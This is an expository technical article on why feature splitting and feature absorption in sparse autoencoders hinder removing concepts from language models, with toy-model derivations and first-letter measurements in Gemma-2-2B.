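# Feature absorption and splitting as obstacles to removing concepts with sparse autoencoders

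## Sparse autoencoders and what removing a latent is meant to do

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal activity of a larger one as a short list of active units, or latents. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside neural networks, apply SAEs mostly to language models, hoping that each latent will stand for one concept that a person can recognise. If it does, removing a concept from a model only requires finding its latent and switching it off. But trained SAEs often divide a concept among several latents (feature splitting), or the latent that seems to represent the concept fails to activate in some cases where the concept is present (feature absorption). It is then unclear what switching off a latent has removed.

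### Concepts as directions

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, every token has an activation, a list of numbers that later layers read and modify. In Meta's Llama 2 7B the list is 4,096 numbers long. A neuron's output is one number in such a list, and a single neuron often doesn't correspond to a single concept. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one neuron in a small language model that responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Silencing it to remove Korean from the model would also disturb the other three.

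Directions look more promising. Under the linear representation hypothesis, each concept corresponds to a direction in activation space, meaning a fixed pattern across all the numbers in an activation. An activation is then roughly the sum of the directions of the concepts present, each scaled by its strength. An early sign of this came from word embeddings, the vectors that represent words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result close to the vector for "queen".

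A space of *n* dimensions holds only *n* directions at right angles to each other, but the number of directions at *almost* right angles grows exponentially with *n*. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained tiny networks to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Storing more concepts than there are dimensions is called superposition. It causes some interference, because a reading along one direction also picks up a little of its neighbours. Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how far their toy results carry over to real networks, but superposition has remained the main reason for building SAEs. Superposition also limits how precisely a concept can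 be deleted. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that a change along one direction changes the reading along every direction that overlaps with it.

A researcher who knows in advance which concept to look for can estimate its direction with a linear probe. This is a simple classifier, usually a logistic regression, that takes an activation $x$ and returns the probability that the concept is present:

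$$p = \sigma(w \cdot x + b)$$

Here $\sigma$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training on labelled examples sets the weights $w$, which point along the concept direction. Researchers working on deletion use probes to find a direction to compare latents with, and to check whether a concept is still readable after an attempt to remove it. However, Shi and colleagues note that even randomly initialised networks make many properties of the input linearly readable, so a probe can succeed on a property that the model never uses. Only an intervention, in which researchers change the activation and observe the output, can show whether the model uses the property.

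### What a sparse autoencoder computes

A probe needs labels, and it finds only the concept it was trained on. An SAE needs no labels and proposes the candidate concepts itself. It has two halves, an encoder and a decoder:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The encoder turns the activation $x$ into a much longer list $f$ with one entry per latent. The ReLU function replaces negative values with zero, and a latent "fires" on a token when its entry is above zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation. Each latent $i$ has a decoder direction $d_i$, a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, and adds $f_i d_i$ to the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. The encoder therefore determines when a latent fires, and the decoder determines what it contributes. These may not match, and much of the trouble with absorption comes from that mismatch.

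Training adjusts both halves to make a loss as small as possible. In its basic form, which Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a benchmark for SAEs, take as their starting point, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert_1$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity term, in which the L1 norm $\lVert f \rVert_1$ adds up the sizes of all the latents' activations and the coefficient $\lambda$ sets how heavily that sum counts. L1 is an imperfect stand-in for the measure researchers care about, the L0, which is the average number of latents that fire per token. A lower L0 means a sparser SAE. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, object that the L1 penalty also shrinks every activation toward zero. Their alternative, TopK, keeps the *k* largest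 latents on each token and sets the rest to zero, which fixes the L0 directly and leaves only the reconstruction error in the main loss.

SAEs also differ in width, the number of latents in the dictionary. Gao and colleagues trained one with 16 million latents on GPT-4. The main comparison in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (Farrell, Lau and Conmy, 2024) uses a more typical research SAE with about 16,000 latents, of which about 59 fire on an average token.

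SAEs never reconstruct activations perfectly. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations at one layer with their SAE's reconstructions, the model predicted text only as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power.

The loss has no term for concepts. An SAE of unlimited width could give every possible activation its own latent, reconstruct perfectly with an L0 of 1, and explain nothing, as both Gao and colleagues and Karvonen and colleagues point out. *C²R* (2026), which proposes a new training penalty, starts from the ideal that each latent should match exactly one meaningful concept. That ideal is therefore an empirical hope about what sparse training tends to produce. Bricken and colleagues gave it some support when they found latents specific to Arabic script and to base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits, and showed that these were working parts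 of the model which no single neuron matched. Because it is still an open question whether an SAE's units coincide with what the model itself represents, careful writers such as Shi and colleagues call the units "latents" and reserve "features" for what the model represents.

### Two uses and two kinds of edit

Bricken and colleagues expected that a good dictionary would, among other benefits, let people change a model's behaviour predictably by changing the values of a few latents. Two uses build on this idea.

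Unlearning removes a body of knowledge from a model while limiting damage to its other abilities. Farrell and colleagues worked on knowledge relevant to biological weapons, which a developer might want to remove before releasing a model. They selected latents that fire often on text about the unwanted subject and rarely on ordinary text, and suppressed them. Methods that retrain the model's weights already unlearn fairly well, but it is hard to tell what they removed. With latents, a person could see what the edit removed, and so have better grounds for believing that the knowledge is gone rather than hidden.

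Disentanglement is the finer task of changing one attribute of a thing without changing its others. *RAVEL*, a dataset from Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), tests this using cities. For example, a test can replace the part of the activation for "Paris" that should carry the city's continent with the value it would have for "Tokyo". The model should then place Paris in Asia but still complete "People in Paris speak" with "French". If it answers "Japanese", the replaced part carried more than the continent. Huang and colleagues also point out a limit on every test of this kind. Two attributes may be inseparable in the model itself, in which case no tool could separate them.

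To switch a latent off, researchers use either zero ablation or negative clamping. Zero ablation sets the latent's activation to 0. Negative clamping, the method of Farrell and colleagues, sets it to a fixed negative value $-c$ whenever it fires, and leaves it at 0 otherwise. An experimenter can add back whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct, so that the chosen latent is the only thing that changes. The edited activation $x'$ is then

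$$x' = x - f_i\,d_i \quad \text{(zero ablation)}, \qquad x' = x - (f_i + c)\,d_i \quad \text{(negative clamping, if } f_i > 0\text{)}$$

Zero ablation removes exactly what the latent contributed to the activation. Clamping to a negative value removes that contribution and then pushes the activation in the opposite direction. For a latent that fires at 5, a clamp at −20 moves the activation five times as far as zeroing would. Farrell and colleagues used clamping because zeroing had almost no effect in their models. Neither edit changes anything on a token where the latent doesn't fire, so if the concept is present there, it remains however large $c$ is.

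Neither edit changes the model's weights, so the knowledge stays in the network and anyone who has the weights can run the model without the edit. The method therefore suits models that outsiders can access only through a company's servers.

### Completeness and isolation

Karvonen and colleagues name two properties that an SAE needs if zeroing a few latents is to remove a concept cleanly. The first is completeness, which means that the chosen latents carry all of the target concept, so zeroing them removes it everywhere. The second is isolation, which means that those latents carry nothing else, so zeroing them harms nothing else.

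Zero ablation tests these properties more strictly than negative clamping does. Karvonen and colleagues argue that pushing hard on a few important latents can be enough to change a model's behaviour even when the concept is spread over many others. A model that stops answering questions after negative clamping may therefore still represent most of what the questions were about. Zero ablation removes only the contribution of the chosen latents, so it eliminates the concept's influence completely only if the experimenter has found every latent that carries it. Even then, some of the concept may remain in the part of the activation that the SAE did not reconstruct. Shi and colleagues review evidence that this part has systematic structure.

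### Splitting, absorption, composition and hedging

Interpretability researchers have described four ways in which latents and concepts fail to line up.

Bricken and colleagues described feature splitting in 2023, in which a concept that has one latent in a smaller SAE is split among several latents in a larger one. In their small model, an SAE with 512 latents had a single latent for base64 text, an SAE with 4,096 had three, and an SAE with 16,384 had many more.

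*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) coined the term "feature absorption" for when a general concept's latent does not fire on some examples of that concept, and a more specific concept's latent supplies the general concept's direction instead. In the paper's leading example, a latent for "starts with S" fires on most words that begin with S but not on "short". A latent for the word "short" fires on it and also supplies the S direction.

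In feature composition, a sparse autoencoder merges independent concepts that occur together into one latent. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, give the example of a latent for "red triangle" instead of separate latents for "red" and "triangle".

*Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) describes a problem that occurs when an SAE has too few latents to give each concept its own. A latent then mixes in parts of correlated concepts that have no latent. For example, if a small SAE has a latent for dogs but none for leashes, the dog latent might include a little of the leash concept.

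Judging by the definitions alone, splitting threatens the completeness of a deletion, though perhaps not badly. The *Absorption* paper reports an SAE with separate latents for words that start with a lowercase "l" and a capital "L". It describes this as mostly harmless because the latents are easy to recognise, and a researcher can remove both. Absorption is a worse problem because a latent for "short" gives no sign that it also holds part of "starts with S". Zeroing the S latent leaves the first-letter information in place on "short", while zeroing the "short" latent removes some spelling information along with the word. Composition and hedging mainly threaten isolation, since deleting "red triangle" also deletes some of "triangle".

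*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) defines splitting and absorption in terms of sets. Let $\theta$ be the set of inputs on which a latent fires. Splitting means that a broad latent's set is roughly the union of several narrower ones, $\theta \approx \theta_1 \cup \dots \cup \theta_r$, with almost no overlap between them. Let $C_{\text{child}}$ be the inputs that contain the specific concept, all of which also contain the general one. Absorption occurs when the general concept's latent fails to fire on a nonzero share of $C_{\text{child}}$. This is looser than the definition in the *Absorption* paper, which also requires another latent to carry the missing direction. The difference matters for deletion because a latent can also miss a case when its threshold is too high, and counting these misses would not distinguish that from absorption.

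All four definitions assume a list of the concepts the model really has, and no such list exists for a trained language model. Leask and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, trained SAEs on the decoder directions of other SAEs and found that latents in large dictionaries often break down into combinations of latents from smaller ones. This looks like composition, and it shows that such latents are not the smallest units available, but the model itself might represent "red triangle" as a single concept. Shi and colleagues argue more generally that a merged latent is an error only relative to a stated target, and that an SAE describes the model correctly when it reproduces a merger already present in the model.

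## Theory and toy models: why sparsity merges and divides concepts

Researchers know the true concepts in a toy model, unlike in a trained language model, because they choose them. They pick some concept directions, add them up to make artificial activations, train an SAE on those activations, and compare its latents with the original directions. Some cases, including absorption, are simple enough to work out by hand.

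### Why absorption lowers the loss

Suppose a parent concept and a child concept have directions $p$ and $c$, which are orthogonal unit vectors. The child never appears without the parent, just as the word "short" never appears without an initial S. The inputs to consider are then $x = p$, when only the parent is present, and $x = p + c$, when the child is present too.

A clean SAE has one latent with decoder direction $p$ and another with decoder direction $c$. On a child input both fire at 1, so the L0 is 2 and the L1 is 2. Now turn the second latent's decoder direction to $(p+c)/\sqrt{2}$, where dividing by $\sqrt{2}$ keeps the length at 1. This latent can rebuild a child input alone by firing at $\sqrt{2}$:

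$$\sqrt{2}\cdot\frac{p+c}{\sqrt{2}} = p + c$$

The L0 has fallen from 2 to 1 and the L1 from 2 to 1.41, while the reconstruction is still perfect. Parent-only inputs have the same L0 and L1 as before. The loss includes only reconstruction error and sparsity, so the second SAE has the lower loss, even though its parent latent doesn't fire on any child input. The average reduction depends on how common the child is. If the parent appears on 25% of inputs and the child on 5%, the pair's average L0 falls from 0.30 to 0.25 and its average L1 from 0.30 to about 0.27.

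The encoder has to keep the parent latent inactive on child inputs, and weights of $p - c$ are enough to do this. They give 1 on a parent-only input and $(p-c)\cdot(p+c) = 1 - 1 = 0$ on a child input. A single parent latent can also have many such exceptions. With weights $p - c_1 - c_2 - \dots - c_m$, it stays inactive on all *m* children, provided their directions are at right angles.

Chanin and colleagues turned this argument into a proof by moving gradually from the clean SAE to the absorbing one. A number $\delta$ between 0 and 1 sets the amount of absorption. The parent latent has encoder weights $p - \delta c$ and decoder direction $p$. The child latent has encoder weights $c$ and decoder direction $c + \delta p$. On a child input the parent latent fires at $1-\delta$ and the child latent at 1, which gives

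$$(1-\delta)\,p + (c + \delta p) = p + c$$

The reconstruction is perfect whatever the value of $\delta$. If $q_{\text{both}}$ is the probability of a child input and $q_{\text{alone}}$ that of a parent-only input, the average L1 is

$$q_{\text{both}}\,(2-\delta) + q_{\text{alone}}$$

Its slope is $-q_{\text{both}}$, so as long as the child appears at all, more absorption lowers the loss until $\delta$ reaches 1 and absorption is complete.

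A small flaw in the proof is that the child latent's decoder direction grows from length 1 to length $\sqrt{2}$ as $\delta$ rises, which lets the latent produce the same output from a weaker activation. Developers often fix decoder directions at length 1 to prevent this. With the length fixed, the L1 on a child input is $1 - \delta + \sqrt{1+\delta^2}$, which falls from 2 to 1.41 rather than from 2 to 1. It still falls steadily as $\delta$ rises, so the conclusion holds. A larger problem is that the proof compares only SAEs of this one form, and some quite different SAE might do better than all of them.

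A result from the MAIS research agenda, a set of open problems about superposition, partly fills that gap. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, 2026) reports that the agenda contains a proof that, for two nested features, the best possible dictionary has one direction on the parent and one on the normalised sum, which is the absorbing solution above. The proof assumes that every input gets its ideal activations, whereas a real SAE has to compute them with a simple encoder.

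### What deletion does to an absorbed concept

Suppose someone wants to delete the parent concept from these activations. The table shows how much of each direction remains after an edit, measured by projecting the edited activation onto $p$ and $c$. Every entry would be 1 before any edit.

| Edit | Parent left on a parent-only input | Parent left on a child input | Child left on a child input |
|---|---|---|---|
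| Clean SAE: zero the parent latent | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Absorbing SAE: zero the parent latent | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Absorbing SAE: clamp the parent latent at −20 | −20 | 1 | 1 |
| Absorbing SAE: zero the child latent | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Absorbing SAE: zero both latents | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first row is what the person wants. With the absorbing SAE, zeroing the parent latent leaves the parent at full strength on every child input, which is a fifth of the parent's appearances at the rates used above. Negative clamping leaves the same gap, however strong the clamp. Zeroing the child latent removes both parent and child from child inputs, so someone who meant to delete only the child would also damage the parent.

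In this example, absorption has damaged only the parent latent's encoder, and its decoder direction is still $p$. A researcher could therefore remove the parent concept by subtracting each activation's component along $p$ on every input, whether or not the latent fires, which would turn $p + c$ into $c$. But this edit uses the SAE only to find a direction, which a linear probe could also do, and no longer relies on the latent to detect the concept.

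A parent can split completely among its children if every parent input contains exactly one of $k$ children. The SAE can then drop the parent latent and keep $k$ latents with directions $(p + c_i)/\sqrt{2}$. This again reduces the L0 from 2 to 1, and it needs one latent fewer than the clean solution. With ten equally common children, zeroing nine of the latents leaves the parent untouched on a tenth of its appearances. Zeroing all ten removes the parent everywhere, but also removes everything that distinguished the children. For the separate latents for capital and lowercase "L", that extra loss is only the letter's case, while for a parent like "biology" it would be the content of every subfield.

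### How independent concepts merge

The same arithmetic leads to composition, even without a hierarchy between concepts. Suppose every input shows one colour and one shape, and any colour can go with any shape. Clean latents for "red" and "triangle" both fire on a red triangle, giving an L0 of 2 and an L1 of 2. A single latent along the sum of the two directions represents the same input with an L0 of 1 and an L1 of 1.41. However, composition needs more latents. Five colours and three shapes need eight clean latents but fifteen composed ones, so a wider SAE has more room to compose.

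Deleting red fails as it does for a split parent. Zeroing the "red triangle" latent leaves red on the squares and circles, and zeroing every latent that contains red also removes the shape of every red object.

Composition depends much more than absorption on how often the concepts appear together. Two unrelated concepts that each appear on 5% of inputs will appear together on only 0.25% by chance, whereas a child concept that appears on 5% of inputs appears with its parent on all of them. The saving per joint appearance is the same, so absorption saves twenty times as much on average, and it needs no extra latent. Composition should therefore occur mainly among concepts that often appear together, in SAEs with spare latents.

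When researchers trained small SAEs on data with two colours and two shapes, most of the latents they found represented colour-shape pairs. This may not have been a mistake, because if colours and shapes only ever appear in pairs, a list of pairs describes the data just as well as separate lists of colours and shapes.

### Toy experiments on absorption

These calculations show which solution has the lower loss, but training might not reach it. Chanin and colleagues tested whether it does, using four features at right angles in 50 dimensions. Feature 0 appeared on 25% of inputs and the other three on 5% each, always at strength 1. They trained an SAE with four latents and an L1 penalty on 100 million of these activations.

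When the features appeared independently, the SAE recovered all four perfectly. In a second run, feature 1 appeared only with feature 0, though still on 5% of inputs. The SAE's latent for feature 0 kept the right decoder direction but stopped firing whenever feature 1 was present, and the decoder direction of the latent for feature 1 combined both features. The SAE recovered features 2 and 3, which remained independent, as cleanly as before. Because the two runs differ only in the hierarchy, this is strong evidence that the hierarchy caused the absorption. In a later run of the same experiment, the latent for feature 1 fired at 1.42 when both features were present, almost exactly the calculated value of $\sqrt{2}$.

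Real features probably vary in strength, so the researchers next let the parent's strength vary a little, which produced what they call partial absorption. When both features were present at strength 1, the child latent fired at 1.27 and the parent latent still fired, but only at 0.22. When the parent's strength was 0.75, the parent latent didn't fire. Chanin and colleagues explain that a latent combining the two directions can only add them in a fixed ratio, so the parent latent fires weakly to correct the amount of the parent direction.

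Partial absorption weakens zeroing much more than clamping. At full strength, zeroing the parent latent would remove only 0.22 of the parent direction and leave 0.78, while clamping it at −20 would still push the activation far past zero. Farrell and colleagues also saw clamping have a much larger effect than zeroing in their unlearning work, although they didn't check for absorption and other causes could produce the same pattern.

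Absorption can occur even when the hierarchy isn't strict. In another run, the child appeared with the parent 95% of the time and alone the other 5%. When both were present, the parent latent fired at 0.67 instead of 1, so the child latent had absorbed about a third of the parent direction. As a result, the child latent wrongly adds some of the parent when the child appears alone. A heavier sparsity penalty favors absorption despite this error. In a follow-up that raised the L1 coefficient from 0.005 to 0.02, the parent latent did not fire at all when both were present.

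Absorption can occur without an L1 penalty. Chanin and colleagues also trained a BatchTopK SAE, which has no L1 term and instead keeps a fixed average number of latents per input. Their data had 12 features, including a parent that appeared on 40% of inputs and a child that appeared on 60% of those. The SAE could use two latents per input on average, and it showed clear absorption. This may be largely due to the tight budget. The feature rates add up to an average of 2.14 true features per input, slightly more than the SAE could represent separately, and absorption reduces the number of latents needed to 1.90. The experiment shows that a tight budget leads to absorption, but not whether absorption would also occur with a larger one.

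All these solutions depend on a mismatch between encoder and decoder. The parent latent subtracts the child direction only in its encoder, and the child latent includes the parent direction only in its decoder. Tying the weights removes this mismatch by forcing each latent to use the same direction for both. A tied latent along $(p+c)/\sqrt{2}$ would activate at 0.71 on a parent-only input, where it should be zero, and spoil the reconstruction. In follow-up experiments, tying the weights eliminated absorption in the four-feature model. It also worked with ten features in nine dimensions, but the reconstruction was no longer perfect. These experiments didn't include a real model. Real models have far more features than dimensions, so the loss of accuracy could be much larger.

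### When the parent replaces its children

*HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses "absorption" for nearly the opposite outcome. In its theory, a shared parent direction replaces the child directions. For example, a latent for "fruit" survives, and the latents for "apple" and "pear" disappear.

Their model has a parent direction $v$ and $K$ children with directions $u_i = v + \alpha r_i$. Each $r_i$ is what distinguishes one child from the others, and $\alpha$ is the size of that difference. All the $r_i$ have length 1 and are at right angles to $v$ and to one another. When $k$ children are present at once, the activation is their sum, $kv$ plus $k$ small differences. The loss is the squared error plus a fixed charge $\lambda$ for each latent that fires. Zhang and colleagues compare two ways of encoding this activation:

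- One latent per child rebuilds it exactly and costs $\lambda k$.
- A single parent latent costs only $\lambda$ but loses the differences, an error of $\alpha^2 k$.

The parent latent is cheaper when $\alpha^2 k + \lambda \le \lambda k$, which rearranges to

$$\lambda \ge \lambda_c = \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$, the threshold is 0.5 when two children are present and 0.375 when three are, and it approaches 0.25 with many. The parent latent is therefore favored when the sparsity penalty is high, the children differ little and several appear together. If only one child is present, there is no threshold, because one child latent incurs no more penalty than one parent latent and produces no error. Absorption in language models usually involves only one child. For example, the token "short" is a single word, and no other word shares its position.

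If a single parent latent replaces the children, zeroing it removes the parent completely, but no latent exists for deleting one child. If each child has its own latent, the parent is fully split, as in the deletion example, because each $u_i$ contains $v$. A clean dictionary would have one latent for $v$ and one for each $r_i$. It would need $k+1$ latents to rebuild the activation exactly, always one more than the child latents need, so it never has the lowest loss in this model.

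Zhang and colleagues checked the formula on 30 combinations of family size and $\alpha^2$, and the switch came within about 5% of the predicted threshold each time. This checked the algebra by comparing the costs of the two strategies directly, without training any SAEs. They also trained TopK SAEs, which switched close to the predicted point in 12 of 16 cases. In the other four, all with 16 children, the SAEs kept a parent latent alongside latents for the differences.

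The evidence from a real language model is harder to interpret. A preregistered test failed in Pythia-160m, a small model built for research. The theory predicted a correlation of −0.6 or stronger between a family's estimated threshold and how often its members shared a top latent, but the result was +0.41. Zhang and colleagues traced this to the effect of family size, designed a new measure on the same families and then applied it unchanged to new ones. The new measure replicated, with correlations of −0.605 at layer 6 and −0.914 at layer 11, well outside what randomly assembled families produced. But the threshold estimate uses a family's total size, whereas the theorem uses the number of children present. Because the analysis also holds family size fixed, $\alpha^2$ is almost the only thing that varies. The correlations therefore show that families with more varied members have decoder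 directions less dominated by the parent, but they don't show a threshold. According to a table in *HiPACE*, the theorem also does not predict absorption as Chanin and colleagues define it.

### Whether training reaches these solutions

In the hand calculation, absorption is the best solution available. In *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) instead describe it as a solution where training can get stuck. They prove that whenever an SAE could have one latent for a whole family, such as dog breeds, it could also have a latent for one breed and another for the rest. They connect such patterns to partial minima, points where no small change to the encoder alone or the decoder alone lowers the loss, even though a better solution exists elsewhere.

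The two accounts suggest different remedies. If absorption is a poor solution that training gets stuck in, better optimisation should help. If it is the lowest-loss solution, better optimisation will find it more reliably, and only a change to the loss or the architecture will help. The hand calculation seems closer to the case that matters for deletion. Tang and colleagues assume features so rare that on average no more than one is present at a time, and they treat a parent as a group of sub-concepts, whereas in the "short" example the parent has its own direction, which appears together with the child's. Their theorem also shows only that these patterns are possible, not how often training ends up in one.

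Their more basic result, which applies either way, is that an SAE with more latents than there are features can reach zero reconstruction error without recovering any true features. In their synthetic benchmark of 1,000 features in 768 dimensions, a TopK SAE recovered about 85% of the features and a standard ReLU SAE recovered none.

Plascencia found something similar while looking for absorption on a larger scale. The experiment put 256 features into 64 dimensions and varied the share of features in parent–child pairs from none to all. No SAE recovered every feature, and no latent merged two features, in the 200 main training runs, which followed a protocol fixed in advance, or in another 3,300 that used a faster training method. The SAEs rebuilt the activations almost perfectly, but in the 200 main runs their latents fired 10 to 28 times as often as the true features did, and most latents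 pointed in none of the true directions. Doubling the length of training in one setting changed almost nothing.

This is a reason not to assume that training will produce whatever minimises the loss in a two-feature calculation. It is weaker evidence against absorption itself. A nested child appeared on only one input in 1,024, about a fiftieth as often as in Chanin and colleagues' experiment, so absorbing its parent would have reduced the loss very little. About eight features were present at once, and all the SAEs were of the basic ReLU type that also failed in Tang and colleagues' benchmark. An SAE has to come close to the true features before it can absorb one into another, and these never did. That failure would be worse for deletion than absorption, since most concepts would have no latent of their own to switch off.

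### Linear, nested and orthogonal concepts

Every derivation here assumes that concepts are fixed directions at right angles to each other, and that child concepts rarely or never appear without their parents. Real concepts may violate all of these assumptions, though some violations matter more than others.

The calculation depends least on the assumption that the parent and child directions are orthogonal. If they have a cosine similarity of $\rho$, the combined latent fires at $\sqrt{2+2\rho}$ on a child input. At $\rho = 0.5$ that is 1.73, so absorption lowers the L1 by 0.27, compared with 0.59 for orthogonal directions. The L0 still falls from 2 to 1. Overlap therefore weakens the incentive for absorption under an L1 penalty but leaves it unchanged for an SAE that limits the number of active latents. Plascencia also cites evidence that hierarchically related concepts in language models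 tend to occupy orthogonal directions.

Spelling concepts are strictly nested, because "short" always begins with S, but knowledge concepts are nested more loosely. A passage about anthrax may concern weapons, cattle or a vaccine, so "anthrax" doesn't always imply "weapons". The experiment with 95% co-occurrence suggests that absorption fades gradually as co-occurrence falls, but it tested only one rate below 100%.

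Linearity is the hardest assumption to judge. In the discussion of *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis*, one researcher reports looking through about 2,000 clusters of latents from the language model Mistral 7B and finding clearly interesting shapes only for the days of the week and the months of the year. The researcher still agrees that the basic picture of features as independent, nearly orthogonal directions is wrong. Harvard CRISP's *Interpretable Artificial and Natural Intelligence*, a description of current research projects, lists kinds of concepts that SAEs often fail to capture, including hierarchical concepts and concepts that no straight boundary can separate. Some theorists have begun to do without such assumptions. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) studies the best dictionaries for data that was not generated by a sparse set of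 features.

If concepts are sets of examples instead of directions, some deletions may be impossible however wide the SAE is. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* proves that a group of ReLU latents that all fire together can pick out a concept exactly only if no outside examples lie between the concept's own. In the toy models, each child concept has its own direction, so no other examples lie among its own. In a real model, examples of one disease might be scattered among examples of others, and then no such group could select that disease without also selecting some examples of other diseases.

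## Measurements in trained models: how often a latent misses its concept

Chanin and colleagues had no list of a language model's true concepts, so they used the first letters of words, which anyone can check from the text. First letters also provide many nested pairs of concepts, such as "short" and "starts with S".

Most of their measurements use Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, and Gemma Scope, a set of SAEs that Google DeepMind trained on its activations. Each prompt gave a few examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", and the model had to supply the first letter of a new word. The researchers trained a linear probe for each letter on the activations at the new word, using 80% of the words for training and 20% for testing. For each letter, they then looked for the latent whose encoder direction was closest to the probe's. Usually one or two latents were clearly closer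 than the rest.

In every SAE, these latents were on average worse than the probes at identifying their letters. In SAEs with a low L0, they had high precision and low recall, so they rarely fired on the wrong letter but missed many words with the right one. In SAEs with a high L0, they had low precision and high recall. Using a letter latent for deletion would therefore leave the letter in place on many words when the L0 is low, and disturb other letters when it is high. The best balance between precision and recall came at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second half, though it varied by letter.

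### The word "short"

Low recall alone doesn't show absorption, so Chanin and colleagues examined one missed word in detail. In a layer 3 SAE with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59, latent 6510 looks like a detector for "starts with S". Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, is 0.81. It doesn't activate on "short", although the probe classifies the word as starting with S and the model can spell it.

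Latent 1085, which responds to forms of the word "short", including "SHORT", fires instead. Its decoder direction has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe direction, about a fifth of the main latent's similarity. But it fires about five times as strongly, so it adds about as much of the S direction as the main latent would have.

Latent 1085 could supply the missing S. To test whether the model uses it, the researchers zeroed one latent at a time, adding back the SAE's reconstruction error, and measured the change in the model's score for "S" as the next token minus its average score for the other 25 letters. Zeroing latent 1085 lowered this difference by more than 6. Every other latent had an effect well below 0.5.

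There was another possible explanation. Latent 1085 presumably carries other information about "short" too, and the model might need to recognise the word before it can spell it. The researchers therefore separated the part of the decoder direction that lies along the probe direction $p$ from the remainder $r$:

$$d_{1085} = (d_{1085}\cdot p)\,p + r$$

Ablating only the part of the latent's decoder direction orthogonal to the probe had no significant effect. That part makes up nearly 99% of the direction's squared length, since the direction's cosine similarity with the probe is 0.12, so the model's answer depended on the small part along the probe. This evidence is causal because the researchers changed the activation and measured the change in the model's answer. The case matches the absorbing solution in the toy models.

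Chanin and colleagues also tried to make the model name a wrong first letter. They zeroed the latent for the true letter and set the latent for a random other letter to its average strength. With the best SAEs, at layers 7 to 9, this worked fairly well on average, but succeeded completely on some words and had no effect on others. Absorption would produce that pattern, though they didn't report whether the unaffected words were the absorbed ones.

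### Counting splits and absorbed words

One word doesn't show how common the problem is. Chanin and colleagues had to distinguish absorption from ordinary splitting, where "L" might split into one latent for lowercase and one for capitals, before they could count cases across hundreds of SAEs.

They detected such splits with *k*-sparse probing. They trained a probe on all the latents, with a penalty that favours using few, kept the *k* latents with the largest weights, and trained an ordinary probe on those alone. If going from *k* to *k* + 1 latents raised the F1 score by more than 0.03, they counted the extra latent as part of a split. For "L", the second latent raised the score by about 0.08, and each later one by less than 0.01. For "N", no extra latent raised it by as much as 0.01. By this measure, sparser SAEs split letters more often.

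Because of the threshold, whether a second latent counts as a split or as absorption depends largely on how many words it covers. If the main latent never fires wrongly and covers 90% of the words that start with a given letter, its F1 score is 0.947. A second latent that covers the other 10% raises the score to 1, which counts as a split. If the main latent covers 99%, a latent for the last 1% raises the score by only 0.005, which is too little to count as a split. Someone who adds latents until the probe stops improving will therefore probably stop before adding a latent like the one for "short".

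To find absorbed words, Chanin and colleagues looked at words on which all the main latents were silent but the probe still gave the right letter. They estimated the effect of zeroing each latent with integrated gradients, a faster approximation to zeroing them one by one. They counted a word as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect had a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe and its effect was at least 1.0 larger than that of any other latent. Then

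$$\text{absorption rate} = \frac{\text{absorbed words}}{\text{words the probe classifies correctly}}$$

They chose these thresholds by inspecting examples, and they expect any required lead between 0.5 and 3.0 to work equally well.

For deletion, the rate is the share of words on which zeroing every main latent would change nothing, although another latent supplies the letter and the model uses it. The true share is probably higher, because the measure leaves out partial absorption and words on which several latents absorb the letter together. The measure also works only up to layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B. By about layer 18, the model has copied the letter from the word to the end of the prompt, where it gives its answer, so changing the activation at the word no longer affects the answer.

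### A score that includes partial absorption

Karvonen and colleagues wanted SAEBench to work at every layer. When they inspected SAEs by hand, they also found many cases that the first measure left out. In some SAEs, most absorption was partial, shared among several latents, or both. They therefore dropped the ablation step and compared how much each latent contributes along the probe direction. If $M$ is the set of main latents and $A$ the set of other latents with a positive contribution, the score for one word is

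$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_{i \in A} f_i\, d_i \cdot p}{\sum_{i \in A} f_i\, d_i \cdot p + \sum_{i \in M} f_i\, d_i \cdot p}$$

The score is 0 if the main latents account for all of the activation's component along $p$. An SAE's overall score is the average over all words the probe classifies correctly.

The table compares the two measures on four invented words, each with a component of 10 along the probe direction. Larger contributions are assumed to have larger ablation effects.

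| Word | From main latents | From other latents | Counted in the absorption rate? | Fractional score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | No | 0 |
| B | 0 | 10, from one latent | Yes | 1 |
| C | 4 | 6, from one latent | No, a main latent fires | 0.6 |
| D | 0 | 5 each, from two latents | No, neither has the larger effect | 1 |

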